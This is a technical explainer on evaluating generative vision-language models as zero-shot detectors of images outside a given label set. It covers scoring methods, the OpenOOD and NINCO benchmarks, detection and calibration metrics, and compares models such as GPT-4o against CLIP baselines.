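# Generative vision-language models as zero-shot detectors of images outside a label set

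## What makes an image unfamiliar, and how is its detection measured?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing that an image belongs to none of the classes a classifier can choose from. Suppose a user gives an image model a list of 200 class names, including goldfinch, tree frog and ambulance, and then shows it a photograph of a caracal, a medium-sized wild cat that is not on the list. A plain classifier can only output one of the 200 names, so it mislabels the caracal. A classifier with a working detector accepts photographs of goldfinches but flags the caracal, so that a person can look at it or the system can decline to answer.

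Researchers used to train a detector for each such task. A generative vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, takes a picture and a written instruction and answers in text, so it needs only the list and a question. *Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) tested several of these models with a list of 200 names. Given a picture of a caracal, the open-source model InternVL2-26B named the animal, described its reddish-brown coat and ear tufts, and answered "none of these classes" with a confidence of 99 out of 100.

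### From the training data to the list

That answer fits poorly with the older definition of an unfamiliar image, which is based on the data a classifier learned from. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detection methods, describes the task as finding test images that come from a different distribution than the training images. This works well enough for a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle, since anything outside the ten is both new to the classifier and absent from its options. But when a model is trained on web-scale data, an image can be absent from the options and still resemble images in the training data. CLIP, which matches images with texts, learned from 400 million image-text pairs. If a model can describe a caracal's ear tufts, its training data presumably included caracals, so by the older definition the caracal photograph is in distribution and there is nothing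 to detect. Outside testers also can't search a commercial model's training set to check.

Researchers now define familiar images by a list of class names, called the label set. An image is familiar if its true class is in the label set and an outlier if it is not. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines the known classes by the classification task and explicitly sets aside the pre-training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines the images to detect as those that belong to none of the classes the user provides as text. Kim and colleagues extended this definition from CLIP to generative models. Papers still call the two kinds of image "in-distribution" (ID) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD), terms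 left over from the older meaning.

Whether an image is an outlier then depends on the picture and the list, not on the model. Adding "caracal" to the 200 names makes the same photograph familiar without changing the model. Image quality and style don't matter either. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the successor to the 2022 benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that a blurry dog is still a dog. Their formal definition of out-of-distribution data still works fairly well here, because it doesn't require the reference distribution to be the training data. It compares two distributions over images and their labels, and counts one as out of distribution if nearly all of its mass lies where the other has practically none. For example, pictures of cars are out of distribution for a dataset of labelled animals. Their informal gloss, that a model cannot generalise to such images, fails for a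 model that recognises caracals.

A definition based on a label set depends on the meaning of the class names, which can be ambiguous. ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has an orangutan class whose keywords include both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the Latin name of the Bornean species alone, so it is unclear whether a Sumatran orangutan is an outlier. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) concludes that it cannot count as one, because the keyword "orangutan" fits. *OODBench* (2026) goes further and calls category-based definitions inadequate for vision-language models.

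### Similarity scores and written answers

CLIP is a contrastive model that turns an image and a text separately into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores the pair by how similar the embeddings are. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so a photograph should end up closer to the name of its own class than to other class names.

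Ming and colleagues made this into a detector that needs no training images from the task. They write each class name into a sentence $t_i$ ("this is a photo of a ...") and compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding $I(x)$ and the sentence embedding $T(t_i)$:

$$s_i(x)=\frac{I(x)\cdot T(t_i)}{\lVert I(x)\rVert\,\lVert T(t_i)\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. A softmax then converts the $K$ similarities into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest share is the image's score:

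$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

They call this maximum concept matching (MCM). The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the softmax exaggerates differences, and is 1 unless they say otherwise. An image whose score reaches a threshold counts as familiar and gets the class with the highest similarity; otherwise it counts as an outlier. They choose the threshold so that a large share of familiar images, for instance 95%, passes.

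Maximum concept matching applies a softmax to the similarities instead of using the highest one directly, because Ming and colleagues found that the highest similarities of familiar images and outliers can overlap a good deal. An outlier tends to be about equally similar to every name, whereas a familiar image has one name that stands out, and the softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. In an invented example with 200 names, image A has a similarity of 0.30 to its best name and 0.28 to each of the others, while image B has 0.27 and 0.17. Raw similarity ranks A higher. Maximum concept matching gives A 0.0051 and B 0.0055, and so ranks B higher, which is probably right. Ming and colleagues also prove that if the similarities of outliers are close enough to uniform, the softmax at a sufficiently high temperature accepts no more outliers than raw similarity does. The scores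 only have to put the images in the right order, so it doesn't matter that they make little sense as probabilities (an even split over 200 names already gives 0.0050 each).

In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the highest similarity is on average greater for familiar images. They also studied a common extension that adds a sentence for everything unlisted, such as "an unrelated object", and treats similarity to that sentence as evidence that the image is unfamiliar. This separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. Such detectors tolerated image noise fairly well but were highly sensitive to how the sentences were phrased, so a contrastive model is not necessarily a stable alternative to prompting.

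A generative model takes the image and the whole label list in one prompt and returns text. Kim and colleagues asked for a class and a set of confidences in a fixed format and extracted both from the reply. A contrastive model always returns one similarity for each pair of image and name, and an image's similarity to "goldfinch" does not depend on the other names on the list. It cannot decline to answer or produce a name that is not on the list. A generative model may reply with a listed class, a rejection of all the listed classes, an unlisted name such as "caracal", or a refusal to answer, and the tester has to decide how to convert each kind of reply into a number.

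With either model, the tester wants a membership score, which is a number for each image that is higher when the image is more likely to be familiar. Kim and colleagues call this number the "OoD score", although a high value means that the image is probably not an outlier.

### Near and far outliers

Kim and colleagues took their list from *OpenOOD v1.5*. Its ImageNet-200 benchmark uses 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes as the label set and pairs 9,000 familiar test images with five sets of outliers, two near and three far. Near outliers resemble the listed classes in meaning, as a caracal resembles other animals, while far outliers do not.

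| Outlier set | Group | Images | Contents | Share showing an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | near | 5,879 | 64 hand-checked classes, caracal among them | none, by design |
| SSB-Hard | near | 49,000 | 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| iNaturalist | far | 10,000 | plants | 2.5% |
| Textures | far | 5,160 | surface patterns, such as stripes | about 20% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 15,869 | varied photographs from Open Images | 4.9% |

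Kim and colleagues swap the counts for Textures and OpenImage-O, evidently by mistake. OpenImage-O began with 17,632 images, and Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,763 for tuning, leaving 15,869. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), for instance, still uses the five sets.

The split between near and far sets is less principled than it sounds. In *OpenOOD*, the near sets differed from familiar images only in meaning, while the far sets also differed in visual style. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them instead of by meaning, because it is hard to tell what is far from all of a thousand varied classes. Near outliers are therefore harder for ordinary classifiers by construction. If generative models also do worse on near outliers, that is an empirical finding, because no generative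 model was used to group the sets.

Detection difficulty also varies between classes within a near set. Bitterwolf and colleagues broke down the results on NINCO by class, using the full 1,000-name list. Their best detector wrongly accepted 98% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, which models often confuse with sea lions, but none of the images in several other classes. It accepted 53% of the caracal images, compared with 79% for the standard baseline, which scores an image by the same classifier's highest softmax probability.

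The last column of the table comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who checked 400 random images from each of the older sets for objects of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The striped pictures in Textures, for example, often show a zebra. If a detector recognises the zebra and accepts the picture, the benchmark wrongly counts this as an error. This penalises good models more than weak ones, because a weak model misses the object in the background and its rejection is counted as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such pictures, the share of wrongly accepted outliers fell by more than half in some cases.

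They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid the problem. They checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, species taxonomies and Wikipedia to make sure that it did not fall under an ImageNet class. Then they inspected every picture themselves, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of the 1,000 class names, and removed any picture that was doubtful or showed even part of an object from those classes.

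The shares of contaminated images are probably lower for the 200-name list than in the table, though how much lower is unclear. A picture that shows one of the 1,000 classes may well show one of the 800 that ImageNet-200 leaves out. I would still treat pooled results with some suspicion. Kim and colleagues ran a quarter of the benchmark, and SSB-Hard supplies 11,770 of the 20,831 outliers in that quarter, so a figure for "all outliers" depends mostly on the most contaminated set.

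*OpenOOD v1.5* also has a smaller benchmark built on CIFAR-10, which contains low-resolution pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which both show objects. The far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Kim and colleagues also used this benchmark, mainly to test how low resolution affects models. They moved Tiny ImageNet to the far group, so their near and far averages do not match those of Zhang and colleagues.

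### Ranking, thresholds and confidence

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen outlier, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose four familiar images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four outliers score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The familiar image scores higher in every one of the 16 possible pairs except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 94%.

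A working detector needs a threshold. FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set to let through at least 95% of familiar images. A lower FPR@95 is better. With four familiar images, all four must pass, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4. One of the four outliers, at 0.6, also passes, which gives an FPR@95 of 25%. The familiar image at 0.4 alone causes this error, since without it the threshold could be 0.7 and no outlier would pass.

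Papers differ in which group they call "positive". Ming and colleagues and Bitterwolf and colleagues use familiar images, as above. Zhang and colleagues use outliers, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. This choice doesn't affect the AUROC, but it can change FPR@95. On the eight scores, both versions happen to give 25%, but if the 0.6 were 0.75, the version with familiar images as positive would stay at 25% and the other would rise to 50%.

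The two measures can also give very different results on the same data. Kim and colleagues report that InternVL2-76B, a larger relative of the model that rejected the caracal, has an AUROC of 95.57% on the iNaturalist outliers but an FPR@95 of 100%. Its ranking is nearly perfect, yet every outlier is accepted. This can happen when many images share the same few scores. For example, if 92 of 100 familiar images score 1 and the other 8 score 0, while 99 of 100 outliers score 0 and one scores 1, the AUROC is 95.5%. But a threshold above 0 accepts only 92% of the familiar images, so the threshold must drop to 0 to reach 95%, and at 0 every image is accepted.

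A small shift in scores can change FPR@95 sharply. On a smaller sample of the same benchmark, with 400 familiar images instead of 2,200, the same model had an AUROC of 96.43% and an FPR@95 of 2.20%. The ranking hardly changed between the samples. Most likely, the share of familiar images above the bottom score was just over 95% in the smaller sample and just under 95% in the larger one.

Detection scores mean little unless the outlier set is also reported. With the 1,000 ImageNet-1K names as the label set, Ming and colleagues tested maximum concept matching with a mid-sized CLIP model on four outlier sets of plants, scenes and textures, and got an average AUROC of 90.77%. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the same method with the same size of CLIP on another outlier set, NINCO, and got 74.9%.

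AUROC and FPR@95 ask only whether familiar images score above outliers. Two further measures ask whether a confidence tells the user anything about the chance of a correct answer, and Kim and colleagues computed both on familiar images alone. Expected calibration error (ECE) checks the confidences as probabilities. Sort the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

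$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

If a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 and seven are right, that bin has a gap of 0.2.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) depends only on the order of the confidences. With the answers ranked from most to least confident, it is the average of the error rates among the top one, the top two and so on down to all of them. If only the third of four ranked answers is wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.15. If only the last is wrong, the AURC falls to about 0.06, because a user could have avoided the error by dropping the least confident answer. Lower is better for both measures.

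Dividing every confidence score by ten leaves AUROC, FPR@95 and AURC unchanged, because the order stays the same, but it can make the ECE much worse. Maximum concept matching at temperature 1 is similar, with scores near 0.005 that rank images usefully but are worthless as probabilities. A model can also have a good ECE but a poor AURC. In Kim and colleagues' test, LLaVA-v1.6, a small open-source model, classified only 2.45% of familiar images correctly, mostly because it rejected them as outliers, while InternVL2-76B got 88.3% right. LLaVA-v1.6 still had the better ECE, at 0.044 against 0.055, though its AURC was far worse, at 0.888 against 0.075. Its ECE was presumably low because it put very little confidence on any listed class, which roughly matched its accuracy.

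## How is a verdict or a score obtained from a generative model?

A contrastive model has one obvious output, the similarity between an image and each class name. With a generative model, the tester has to choose which output to use. Any user of a commercial service can read the text of the reply. The model also assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a tester with access to these probabilities can use them as scores.

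| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Tested on outliers to a label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question about membership | text reply | yes or no | no known test |
| Choice from the list plus a rejection option | text reply | a listed class or a rejection | yes |
| Stated confidence for the chosen class | text reply | a class and one number | no known test |
| Stated confidence for every class | text reply | one number per class | yes |
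| Probability of "Yes" | token probabilities | one number per question | no known test |
| Trained probe | scores for the whole vocabulary, labelled training images | one number per image | no known test |
| Agreement across samples | several text replies | share of replies that agree | no known test |
| Free naming, then matching | text reply, text encoder | a name and the nearest listed class | accuracy on familiar images only |

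Only the probe needs training. It also needs open weights in practice, because commercial services return probabilities for a few likely tokens at most.

### Answers without a number

The most direct method is to give the model the label set and ask whether the picture shows anything on it. The reply is short and easy to read, but it allows only two scores, so there is no threshold to adjust. If the model answers yes for a share $a$ of familiar images and a share $b$ of outliers, the AUROC is $(1+a-b)/2$. With $a$ = 90% and $b$ = 20%, the AUROC is 85%. The FPR@95 is 100%, because fewer than 95% of familiar images get a yes. A yes also doesn't identify the picture's class.

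Adding a rejection option, such as "none of these classes", to the list lets one reply give both the class and the verdict, but only if the model uses the option. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by altering multiple-choice questions about images so that none of the offered answers was right. In one part of the benchmark, absent answer detection, the correct answer is missing from the options. An outlier presents the same problem, usually with a much longer list of labels. Most models struggled, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, although models such as LLaVA-1.5 did adequately on the ordinary questions. A model that never rejects anything can still do well on ordinary questions, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of detection.

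### One confidence for the chosen class

An early way to get a score was to ask the model to state its confidence. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available GPT-4 model with image input, on 13 datasets of natural, medical and molecular images. OpenAI's limit of 100 and later 500 requests a day kept the random samples to about 180 and 1,800 images per dataset. They prompted the model with the question "What is in this image?" and a list of choices, which for one dataset were dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The model had to fill in a template with its choice, a confidence from 0 to 1 and its reasoning.

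Han and colleagues did not include a rejection option. They were studying changes of domain, style and image noise, so the right answer was supposed to be among the choices. The confidence score is therefore the model's estimate of how likely its choice is to be right, assuming that one of the choices is. A low score might indicate an image outside the label set, but a blurry picture of a dog could produce the same score even if "dog" is one of the choices.

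A rejection option makes a single confidence score harder to use, because its meaning depends on the answer. A confidence of 0.95 for "dog" suggests a familiar image, while 0.95 for "none of these classes" suggests an outlier. The tester can convert the second into a membership score of 0.05, but this assumes the model uses the same scale for both kinds of answer.

### A confidence for every class

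Kim and colleagues avoided this conversion by asking the model for a confidence for each listed class and for the rejection option, so a list of 200 classes requires 201 numbers. Their first prompt, which contained only the task, the list and an output format, often failed. They attributed the failures to the number of confidences requested, since earlier work had asked for only one per image. Their final prompt has four parts.

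The prompt opens with the task of classifying the image into one of the 201 options and giving each option a confidence between 0.00 and 100.00.

The second part explains the rejection option. When the prompt had only the list, the models often responded to outliers by giving the object's real name or declining to pick a class. The explanation tells the model to choose "none of these classes" if it cannot place the image in a listed class, is unsure whether the image belongs to one, or thinks it needs some other class. The second condition also covers difficult images of listed classes. For example, GPT-4o described "a millipede-like structure" in a photograph of a centipede, which was on the list, and gave centipede 40, snail 45 and the rejection option 80. The benchmark counts this as an error, but the answer is defensible under the wording of the prompt.

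Each guideline in the third part addresses a failure that Kim and colleagues had seen. The predicted class must be the one with the highest confidence, at least one confidence must be above zero, every option must have a value, and the prediction must be one of the 201 options. The first rule matters because the class and the score come from different lines of the reply, so they can disagree. For example, one reply predicted "great white shark" but gave that class a confidence of 0 and "hammerhead" a confidence of 100.

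The last part consists of two text-only sample replies, one for a familiar image and one for an outlier. With a single sample, the models tended to imitate it whatever the picture showed. The sample for a familiar image has no value for the rejection option, although the guidelines require one. When a reply leaves out a value, Kim and colleagues fill in zero. In a test with InternVL2-76B, the guidelines and samples together cut the number of failures by nearly 90%.

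The prompt doesn't require the confidences to add up to 100. Kim and colleagues dropped that requirement after noticing that the confidences and predictions improved without it, especially for outliers. GPT-4o's confidences add up to 100 for a bald eagle (98.75 for bald eagle, 1 for vulture and 0.25 for rejection), but to 165 for the centipede. The confidences are better understood as separate ratings than as a probability distribution.

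To turn the ratings into a membership score, Kim and colleagues apply a softmax to all of them, including the rejection option, and take the largest value among the listed classes. With $C$ listed classes, ratings $c_1,\dots,c_C$ and the rejection rating $c_{C+1}$, the score is

$$S(x)=\max_{1\le i\le C}\frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C+1}e^{c_j}}$$

The maximum is taken only over the listed classes, but the rejection option still lowers the score by adding to the softmax denominator. In the centipede reply, the highest-scoring listed class is snail at 45, and the rejection option is at 80. With GPT-4o's numbers used unchanged, the score is about $e^{45-80}$, or $6\times10^{-16}$, so the image counts as an outlier. If the softmax left out the rejection option, the only other values would be centipede at 40 and 198 zeros, and the score would be 0.993. Both scores are extreme because a softmax strongly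 exaggerates gaps on a 100-point scale.

The order of the names on the list also matters, whereas CLIP computes each similarity separately. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 200 names into groups such as birds and vehicles, then moved the group containing the true class to the front or the back of the list. InternVL2-26B classified and detected better with that group in front than with it at the back or with the names in random order. Users can't exploit this without already knowing the answer. The detection result is also hard to interpret because outliers have no true class on the list, so they got a random order in every condition and only the familiar images benefited from the favourable order. Two testers with the same model and the same 200 names can therefore get different results if they order the names differently.

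### Probabilities from the output layer

When a model replies with a confidence of 80, it generates that number as text, like the rest of the reply. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 work on detecting manipulated face images, abandons written scores because the text discards most of the information in the probabilities it was generated from.

The simplest alternative is to read the probability of a single word. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced this as VQAScore, a measure of how well a generated picture matches its description. They give the model the picture and the question "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." Instead of letting the model reply, they supply the answer "Yes" themselves and compute the probability that the model gives to it:

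$$S(x,t)=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid x,\ \text{question about } t)$$

The model generates no text, which rules out refusals and formatting errors. The score is continuous, so users can adjust the threshold. Researchers still use the method for its original purpose. For example, *DEPICT* (2026) uses the VQAScore prompt for one part of its measure.

A tester could apply this method to a label set by asking about each class in turn and using the highest probability of "Yes" as the membership score. A set of 200 classes would require 200 questions per image. The score would resemble CLIP's highest raw similarity, because the model judges each class without seeing the others, and it might have the same weakness if some pictures get a high probability of "Yes" for many classes. A single question about the whole list would take less computation, but the model would have to check all 200 names before producing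 its first word.

The probability of "Yes" has a further complication, which is that the model may also put probability on words that are neither "Yes" nor "No". A picture can then get a low score merely because the model was likely to start its reply with "The". *Emergent Morphing Attack Detection in Open Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) handles this by comparing only the two answers. Its task is to spot morphs, which are face pictures blended from more than one person. It takes the logits of "yes" and "no" (the raw scores before the output layer turns them into probabilities) and applies a softmax to these two alone:

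$$S(x)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Normalization can make a large difference. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) compares a normalized token probability, a raw one and a probability that the model writes as text. For MedGemma-27B, a medical model, on chest X-rays, the AUROCs include:

| Finding | Normalized | Raw | Written |
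|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.923 | 0.920 | 0.723 |
| Lung lesion | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.695 |
| Lung opacity | 0.808 | 0.659 | 0.731 |
| Edema | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.830 |

The normalized probability beat the written one on all ten labels, though the confidence intervals often overlap. The raw probability beat the written one on only seven. So the benefit of switching from text to token probabilities also depends on how the tester computes the score. Checking for an X-ray finding is a fair analogy for checking for a single class in a label set, but not for checking membership in a list of 200.

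The gap can be even wider in small models. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) degraded pictures in 19 ways and compared Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence with a confidence measure taken from inside the model. The average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, even in low light, where accuracy fell to 0.22. The internal measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99. These results come from about 100 pictures per condition, and they concern wrong answers rather than images outside the label set.

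### Trained probes and internal features

A tester with access to the model's weights can use the logits of far more than two words. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) record the logits of the entire vocabulary at the first token of the reply, which is 32,000 numbers for the open-source model LLaVA. They then train a linear classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to predict a property of the input. The first token itself is usually an uninformative word such as "The".

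One of their tasks was to recognize questions that a picture cannot answer, using photographs and questions from blind people. They asked the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5 directly whether each question was answerable. The logit of the relevant answer word gave an AUROC of 75.5%, while a probe on all the logits from the same prompt reached 90.2%. Probes on later tokens did gradually worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model loses information as its answer becomes fixed. If the same holds for outliers, a confidence obtained after the predicted class is a poor indicator of uncertainty.

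Some of this success may come from the datasets. A classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings of the same pictures and questions reached 86.2%, so a tester could get most of this performance without a generative model.

Two further tests are closer to measuring class membership. On questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?", a probe trained on 1,000 images raised LLaVA's accuracy from 87.0% to 90.2% when the absent objects were chosen at random. On the hardest version of these questions, a probe trained on 100 images lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 82.8%. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, probes trained on 16 images per class raised LLaVA's accuracy from 57.1% to 67.6%, still below the 76.2% that CLIP reached without such training.

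None of these tests used images from outside the list. Training a probe to detect such images would require labelled examples of outliers, and a tester rarely knows what the outliers will look like. A probe trained to reject plants might well accept textures. A smaller probe would have the same problem. The method in the face-image work mentioned above uses the logits of just 40 chosen words, 15 for one verdict and 25 for the other, but it still requires training a classifier on them.

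Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid training altogether. They start from the internal features that the last layer converts into a logit for each word, and treat each feature as evidence for or against each word. If $e_j^-$ is the total evidence against word $j$, their measure of ignorance is

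$$\mathrm{IG}=\sum_j e^{-e_j^-}$$

A word with no evidence against it adds 1 to the sum, and a word that the features clearly rule out adds almost nothing. Ignorance is therefore high when the features rule out few words. A second measure, conflict, is high when there is strong evidence both for and against the same words. Both measures can be computed in a single pass through the model but require access to its weights.

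Huang and colleagues tested four open models and found high ignorance in what they call out-of-distribution failures and high conflict in hallucinations. Among recent work on token-level scores, this is probably the closest to the present task, but they describe out-of-distribution inputs as changes of style or quality. A sharp photograph of a caracal involves neither change, and there is no obvious reason for ignorance to be high when a model recognizes the animal but the user left it off the list.

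### Agreement across repeated samples

Generative models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. A tester can ask the question ten times and use the number of replies that place the image outside the label set as the score. This works with any commercial model that allows random sampling, but it costs ten times as much as asking once and gives only eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10.

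The tester also has to decide what counts as agreement. For detection, the better score is the share of replies that name any listed class, rather than the share that name the most common one. Suppose five replies are "goldfinch" and five are "junco", both listed classes. The first score is 1, because all ten replies place the picture inside the label set, while the second is only 0.5, which would suggest doubt. Repetition doesn't help if a model gives the same wrong class to an outlier every time.

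Researchers have mostly tested sampling on open-ended answers, where they need a second model to judge whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. With a fixed list of labels, comparing names is enough. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling with other ways of catching wrong answers on 12 models. On long open-ended replies, methods that compare the meaning of several samples had the best AUROCs. Several scores based on token probabilities averaged only 0.55 to 0.58, barely above chance, and stated confidence did no better. Many tokens in a long reply have nothing to do with whether it is correct, so these results are weaker evidence against using the probability of a single "Yes".

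### Free naming and matching

The last method keeps the list out of the prompt. The model names what it sees, and the tester then looks for that name in the label set. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, turn the model's answer and all the class names into text embeddings and choose the nearest class. They compared this with a prompt that contains all 1,000 ImageNet names:

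| Model | Accuracy with free naming | Accuracy with the full list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% |

Two of the four models did better without seeing the list, LLaVA-OneVision by almost 19 points. Earlier work had found free naming inferior, but Kisel and colleagues attribute those poor results to searching the replies for class names as exact strings.

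As it stands, the method can't detect outliers, because a nearest class always exists. If the model correctly answers "caracal", the matching step replaces the answer with a listed animal and discards the evidence that the image is outside the label set. A tester could use the similarity between the answer and the nearest class name as a membership score. Near outliers would probably remain difficult, since "caracal" is close in meaning to the names of other wild cats.

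The answer can also be too general. "Bird" is a correct name for a goldfinch, but the tester can't tell from it whether the picture shows a listed species. Kisel and colleagues include a few sample answers in the prompt to show how specific the name should be. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier procedure that adds a follow-up question, such as "What type of dog is this?"

A generative model can also help with detection without giving the verdict. *ANTS* (2025) uses the model on earlier test images that look like outliers to help build a set of texts for things outside the label set. The detector then uses an image's match with these texts, much as the CLIP detectors with an added "unrelated object" sentence do. The method needs no training, but the generative model has to stay in GPU memory during testing.

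## Do generative models detect outliers better than image-text similarity scores?

Whether generative models detect outliers better depends on which contrastive model they are compared with. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better than a small contrastive model on every set of outliers. Larger CLIP models with better scoring methods do about as well as GPT-4o on the same benchmark, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

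### The head-to-head test

Kim and colleagues tested generative models on 23,031 images, a quarter of the ImageNet-200 benchmark. They gave each model the four-part prompt with the 200 names and the rejection option, and computed the membership score from the confidences in its reply. Their main table covers three commercial models (the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and four open ones (the 26- and 76-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2, GLM-4v with 9 billion parameters and LLaVA-v1.6 with 7 billion). They left out an eighth model, Qwen-VL-Chat, because fewer than 1% of its replies followed the required format.

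The contrastive baseline was the ViT-B/32 version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. B means that the image encoder is the base size (L means large), and 32 is the width in pixels of the patches the encoder cuts the picture into. Kim and colleagues also copied the results of three vision-only detectors, SCALE, fDBD and AugMix+ASH, from the OpenOOD leaderboard. All three score the output of a conventional classifier trained on labelled pictures of the 200 classes, so they are not zero-shot.

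In the table, accuracy is the share of familiar images that a model classifies correctly. The other columns give AUROCs in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | NINCO (near) | SSB-Hard (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) | All outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.78 | 92.08 | 81.41 | 97.58 | 95.85 | 97.17 | 88.50 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 88.84 | 89.03 | 77.40 | 97.73 | 95.61 | 96.45 | 85.74 |
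| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 87.41 | 85.31 | 78.36 | 92.49 | 89.62 | 90.68 | 83.54 |
| GLM-4v | 69.41 | 79.23 | 74.35 | 83.01 | 83.45 | 83.11 | 77.86 |
| InternVL2-76B | 88.30 | 72.27 | 62.39 | 95.57 | 91.62 | 90.12 | 74.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.06 | 72.18 | 58.09 | 94.93 | 94.28 | 89.71 | 73.69 |
| InternVL2-26B | 90.22 | 58.32 | 52.51 | 81.26 | 85.56 | 74.16 | 61.63 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 2.45 | 50.85 | 48.95 | 50.05 | 59.26 | 49.23 | 50.11 |
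| AugMix+ASH (vision only) | 87.01 | 85.74 | 80.00 | 95.81 | 95.67 | 92.51 | not given |

GPT-4o leads OpenCLIP by 6.8 points on NINCO, 3.1 on SSB-Hard and 5 to 6.5 on the far sets. It also beats AugMix+ASH on every set, though by only 0.2 points on Textures. It averages 86.75% on the near sets and 96.87% on the far sets, compared with 84.84% and 93.98% for SCALE and slightly less for fDBD.

GPT-4o's lead over OpenCLIP looks larger in FPR@95. GPT-4o accepts 23.5% of all outliers, while OpenCLIP accepts 61.4%. On iNaturalist's plant images, the rates are 2.1% and 42.8%.

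Most of the other generative models came close to or beat OpenCLIP only on far outliers, if at all. Claude and InternVL2-76B beat it on iNaturalist and Textures and came within a point of it on OpenImage-O, but on SSB-Hard they trailed it by 20 and 16 points, respectively. Only GPT-4o beat OpenCLIP on both near sets; Gemini beat it only on NINCO. Every generative model did worse on both near sets than on any far set, except LLaVA-v1.6, which was close to chance on almost every set.

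On NINCO, Claude's AUROC is 13 points below OpenCLIP's, but its FPR@95 is better, at 52.9% against 62.3%. Plain yes/no answers would produce the same pattern. If they accepted a = 97% of familiar images and b = 53% of outliers, their AUROC would be $(1+a-b)/2$ = 72%, almost the same as Claude's. The AUROC is low because every accepted outlier ties with the accepted familiar images. A user who wants to keep 95% of familiar images would still have accepted fewer outliers with Claude than with OpenCLIP on NINCO, but not on SSB-Hard, where Claude was worse on both measures.

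High classification accuracy did not guarantee good outlier detection. InternVL2-26B was the most accurate classifier but the second worst at detecting outliers. Its results fit the same formula on all five sets with $a$ at 99.2%, so its 201 confidence values amounted to a yes or no. The answer was yes for nearly every familiar image, but also for 83% of the NINCO outliers and 94% of the SSB-Hard outliers.

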